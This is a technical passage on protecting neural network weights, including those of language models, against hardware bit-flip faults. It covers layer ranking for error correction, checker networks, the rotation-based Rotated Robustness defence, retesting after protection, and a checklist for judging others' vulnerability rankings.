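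Limits on values work best for floating-point numbers, where a harmful bit flip often produces a huge value. *DeepDyve* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) tested such limits on an 8-bit classifier. None of the faults that changed the classifier's answer pushed the largest activation above its normal maximum, so an alarm based on that maximum would have missed them all.

Duplicating computation is expensive. Li and colleagues cite an earlier scheme that added 40% to the computation and caught only 60% of faults. Their own method checks each answer with a much smaller network. If the two networks disagree, the large one runs again and the system accepts its second answer. Relative to one run of the large network,

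added computation = cost of the small network + share of inputs on which the two disagree.

A small network that needs 5% as much computation as the main one and disagrees with it on 8% of inputs adds 13% in total, because the main network runs again after each disagreement. One that needs only 1% but disagrees on 20% adds 21%, so a smaller checker can add more computation overall. In tests on four image datasets, the method removed up to 90% of the risk for about 10% more computation. Risk here weights each error by its consequences, so mistaking a stop sign for a yield sign counts for more than the reverse. The method needs no ranking of weights, but it assumes that the fault has gone by the second run, whereas a corrupted weight in memory would produce the same wrong answer again.

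### Choosing between layers A and B

In the invented network described earlier, layer A has 10 million bits, ten of them harmful, and layer B has 10,000 bits, one of them harmful. Suppose the engineer knows how many harmful bits each layer has, but not where they are.

| Plan | Bits protected | Harmful bits removed, out of 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 random bits of A | 10,000 | 0.01 on average |
| All of B | 10,000 | 1 |
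| All of A | 10,000,000 | 10 |
| All of B and 9,990,000 random bits of A | 10,000,000 | 10.99 on average |
| Both layers | 10,010,000 | 11 |

B should come first whether the budget is 10,000 or 10 million bits. With the larger budget, protecting B first leaves part of A unprotected, but that part contains only 0.01 harmful bits on average. The engineer should therefore rank layers by harmful bits per bit protected and work down the list until the budget runs out.

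This rule can fail if the hardware protects only whole layers. With a budget of exactly 10 million bits, starting with B protects one harmful bit and leaves no room for A, which has ten. Comparing combinations of layers works better in that case. Twenty layers have about a million combinations, which a computer can check in seconds.

Protecting only some of the bits in each weight also reduces overhead. In an 8-bit integer, faults in the lowest four bits can change a weight by at most 15 steps in total, compared with 128 for the sign bit. Leaving those four bits unprotected halves the number of bits to protect and usually makes the model only slightly more vulnerable to faults.

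In *SANAI*, Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues (2026) automate this kind of plan. Their program injects faults into one layer at a time, sorts the layers by lost accuracy, and adds them to the protected set until the set contains a chosen share of the weights. It protects only the top bits of each weight and stores the check bits in the lowest bits of layers that faults damage less, so the model needs no more memory.

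The order doesn't account for how many bits it takes to protect each layer. With A, B and a budget of 10,000 bits, the program would put A first and protect nothing, because A doesn't fit. Rahaman and colleagues report that the fragile layers in their networks held few weights, so this may seldom matter in practice.

Protecting layers with 24.8% of the weights kept a ResNet-18 at 95.0% accuracy at a bit error rate of 6%. That rate is a stress test, since Rahaman and Bhunia give rates of 0.1% to 1% for low-voltage memory. The faults hit only the protected layers, so the result shows that the code can repair those layers but not whether the other three quarters of the weights need protection.

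Rahaman and Bhunia ran the missing test on a ResNet-18 for the same task. With 20% of the weights protected, faults at the same rate in the unprotected weights lowered accuracy from about 95% to 88.0%. With 12.5% protected, accuracy was 88.3%. These are single runs, and the slightly better result with less protection suggests they are too noisy to compare the two levels.

### Rotated Robustness, from random faults to a defence

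*Rotated Robustness* found harmful bits by random testing, worked out what they had in common, changed the model and attacked it again. The random test of OPT-125M mentioned earlier had 500 runs, each with a new seed and about 200,000 bit flips, at a bit error rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴. The model collapsed in 26 of the runs, or 5.2%.

The team then isolated the flip responsible in representative collapsed runs. An early version of the paper describes a binary search that applies half of the flips to a healthy copy of the model, keeps the half that still causes the collapse, and repeats until one flip remains. With 200,000 flips, this takes about 18 rounds. Finally, the team replayed the remaining flip alone. One such flip raised the model's perplexity from 25 to about 2,500.

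Halving the list of flips works when one flip is enough to cause the collapse. If the collapse needs two flips and they fall in different halves, neither half reproduces it, and the tester has to divide the list differently.

The scan also gives a rough count of the harmful bits. If single flips caused all the collapses and the model has h such bits,

share of runs that collapse = 1 − (1 − 0.0003)ʰ.

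At this error rate, the model collapses in 5.2% of runs, or about one in 19, which implies about 180 harmful bits among roughly 680 million. Collapses are this frequent even though a single random flip has less than a one in three million chance of hitting a harmful bit.

The team verified one such bit in each of three models. Each flipped weight multiplied an input whose peak activation was the highest or second highest in its layer. Almalky's team used the same pattern to pick candidates in language models. Three cases are too few to show that all harmful bits follow this pattern, but they suggested a defence.

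The defence mixes each extreme input with others before it reaches the weights. If x is the list of inputs, W the weights, Q a rotation and Qᵀ its reverse, then

xW = (xQ)(QᵀW).

The program stores QᵀW instead of W and rotates the inputs while the model runs. For example, with inputs of 10, 0, 0 and 0 and weights of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, the output is 5. One rotation turns the inputs into 5, 5, 5 and 5 and the weights into 0.5, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1, and the output is still 5.

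Rotation replaces one serious weak point with several milder ones. Before the rotation, a fault that added 1 to the first weight would have changed the output by 10, and the same fault in any other weight would have had no effect. After the rotation, the fault changes the output by 5 whichever weight it hits. If a rotation spread an input of 10 evenly over 4,096 inputs, each would be about 0.16.

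The program ranks the inputs by their peak activation on sample text and mixes the highest-ranked ones most thoroughly. The table compares one harmful bit flip in the unprotected model with 100 flips that progressive bit search selected in the protected one.

| Model, 8-bit weights | Healthy perplexity | Unprotected, one flip | Protected, 100 flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 25.17 | 2,480 | 139.35 |
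| Llama-2-7B | 5.18 | 21,800 | 5.31 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.13 | 428,000 | 6.84 |

Across eight models, the method withstood at least as many chosen flips as any other defence compared before perplexity passed 100. No protected model collapsed in tests with 1,000 random runs, which puts the true collapse rate below about 0.3% by the 3/n limit.

A control experiment shows that the ranking contributed to these results. The team kept the amount of mixing the same but assigned the inputs to it at random. After 100 flips, Llama-2-7B's perplexity was about 181,000, compared with 5.31 when the team used the ranking to assign them. The ranked version did better in all 12 such comparisons.

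An existing rotation from work on quantisation, which uses no ranking, protected the larger models about as well as the ranked method but eventually failed on the small ones. It slowed the processing of prompts by 14% to 68%, while the ranked method slowed it by 5% to 14%. For larger models, therefore, the ranking mainly reduces the slowdown. The ranked method also slowed the generation of each token by 0.5% to 9.8% and added less than 0.6% to storage. The largest model in these tests of speed and storage, Mistral-Nemo, has about 11 billion weights in the protected layers.

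An attacker who knows the rotation can try to recreate the original damage in the rotated weights. In the three models, this took between 1,906 and 12,197 bit flips instead of one. The team warns that fewer flips could ruin a protected model. In OPT-125M, for example, recreating the original fault takes 1,906 flips, but a different set of 100 flips raised the model's perplexity above 100.

The attacks in these tests could flip only the 8-bit weights in the model's main matrices, which are also the only values the method protects. The scales, normalisation weights and token embeddings are unprotected, although a flipped scale changes a whole group of weights at once. Progressive bit search may also be a weak test for Llama-2-7B, because in the comparison by Wang's team it raised that model's perplexity far less often than AttentionBreaker did.

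### Testing again after protection

After the most damaging bits are protected, an attacker can search for the most damaging ones that remain. Rahaman and Bhunia measured this on an 8-bit ResNet-18 that sorts small photographs into ten categories. Without protection, flipping 25 chosen bits reduced its accuracy from 95% to 11%. With error correction for the top 1% of weights, its accuracy was still 93% after 100 flips but only 26% after 200, because the search had moved on to weights ranked just below the protected 1%.

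Preventing any loss at 25 flips required protecting 20% of the weights. With 19.2% protected, the network still lost about half a percentage point. These figures assume that the code repairs every flip in a protected weight, since the team didn't simulate the code itself.

They then retrained the network to make its most sensitive weights less sensitive. With the same 1% protection, it kept 94% accuracy after 300 flips in all three training runs. After 500 flips, two of the networks still had 94% accuracy and the third had fallen to chance accuracy, so a single training run could have made the defence look either excellent or useless.

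Retraining also changed where the most sensitive weights were. None were left in the deep layers, and four fifths of those that remained were in the first convolution and the first group of layers after it. Someone who protected the layers that ranked highest before retraining could have put much of the protection in the wrong layers.

The same experiments show why a team should not judge a defence only by the score used to design it. Here, the score was the size of a weight's gradient times the change in the weight when its sign bit flips. One version of the retraining lowered only the gradients, and the number of weights scored as highly sensitive fell by about two thirds. But when the team actually flipped bits, the worst 100 did as much damage as before, and the network had lost a percentage point of accuracy even without faults.

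Changing the number format also requires a new ranking. The retrained 8-bit ResNet-18 survived 300 flips with 1% of its weights protected. After the team compressed it to an average of about 3.3 bits per weight, its accuracy was 14% after 100 flips with the same share protected. A sign flip in a 3-bit weight is large compared with nearly every value, so no small group of weights stands out anymore.

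Some kinds of compression add new data that faults can corrupt. Ribes and colleagues removed most of the weights from several image classifiers, then replaced those that remained with at most 128 shared values per layer. Each weight becomes a pointer to an entry in a short table. A bit flip in a pointer changes only one weight, while a flip in a table entry changes every weight that uses it, which is about 7,800 weights on average if the layer has a million. They found that one random flip could lower the accuracy of a fully compressed network by up to 13.56%. A table of 128 8-bit values has only 1,024 bits, so, as with layer B, protecting it adds little overhead.

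Merging an adapter into a model, or averaging two models, changes the stored weights. It can also change a layer's largest weight, and therefore how much a bit flip changes any 8-bit weight in that layer. Tests on vision-language models showed that old hotspots often survive such changes, so the old list is a good starting point for a new search but can't replace it.

A retest should use the exact file that will go into service, and should include these steps:

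1. Measure the healthy model's accuracy, speed and memory use with the protection switched on.
2. Replay the faults that did the most damage before.
3. Inject new random faults into everything in memory, including scales, tables and the check bits of the protection itself.
4. Search the protected model again with at least two methods, and let them take the protection into account.
5. Protect a random selection of places at the same cost and repeat the tests. If the result is as good, the ranking has added nothing.

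The third step needs enough runs to reveal an improvement. If an unprotected model collapses in 5.2% of runs, it has about a 7% chance of surviving 50 runs in a row. Fifty runs without a collapse are therefore weak evidence that a defence works, while 500 would be strong evidence.

### A checklist for another team's ranking

| Item | What the team should report | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Fault model | which bits could flip, how many at once, and whether by chance or choice | faults hit only the parts that the team protected |
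| Damage measure | the task, the threshold for harm and how crashes count | overall accuracy stands in for one rare but dangerous mistake |
| Sample size | faults per layer, number of test inputs and margins of error | neighbouring ranks differ by less than the margin |
| Seeds | several draws of faults and inputs, and several trained copies if the method involves training | a single run, or only the best of several |
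| Baseline | the healthy model's score, and a random choice of places at the same cost | a healthy score close to guessing |
| Coverage | the layers, bits and number formats tested | scales, normalisation weights or the output head are missing |
| Independent recheck | new faults or a different search, preferably by another team | the only evidence is the score that produced the ranking |

A ranking based on one measure of damage may protect poorly against another kind of damage. Rahaman and Bhunia also tested an attack that uses 30 flips to make a network mistake one category for another. On the ten-category ResNet-18 with 1% protection, their retraining cut the attack's success rate from 92.7% to 3.9%. On a ResNet-50 with 1,000 categories, it cut the rate only from 97.3% to 96.0%. They had ranked the weights by their effect on all categories together, so a weight that matters to only one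 category in a thousand ranked low.

An independent recheck can be much smaller than the original campaign. Suppose a team reports that 10% of faults are harmful in one layer and 2% in another. If those figures are right, injecting 100 new faults into each layer has less than a 1% chance of producing a tie or reversing the order.
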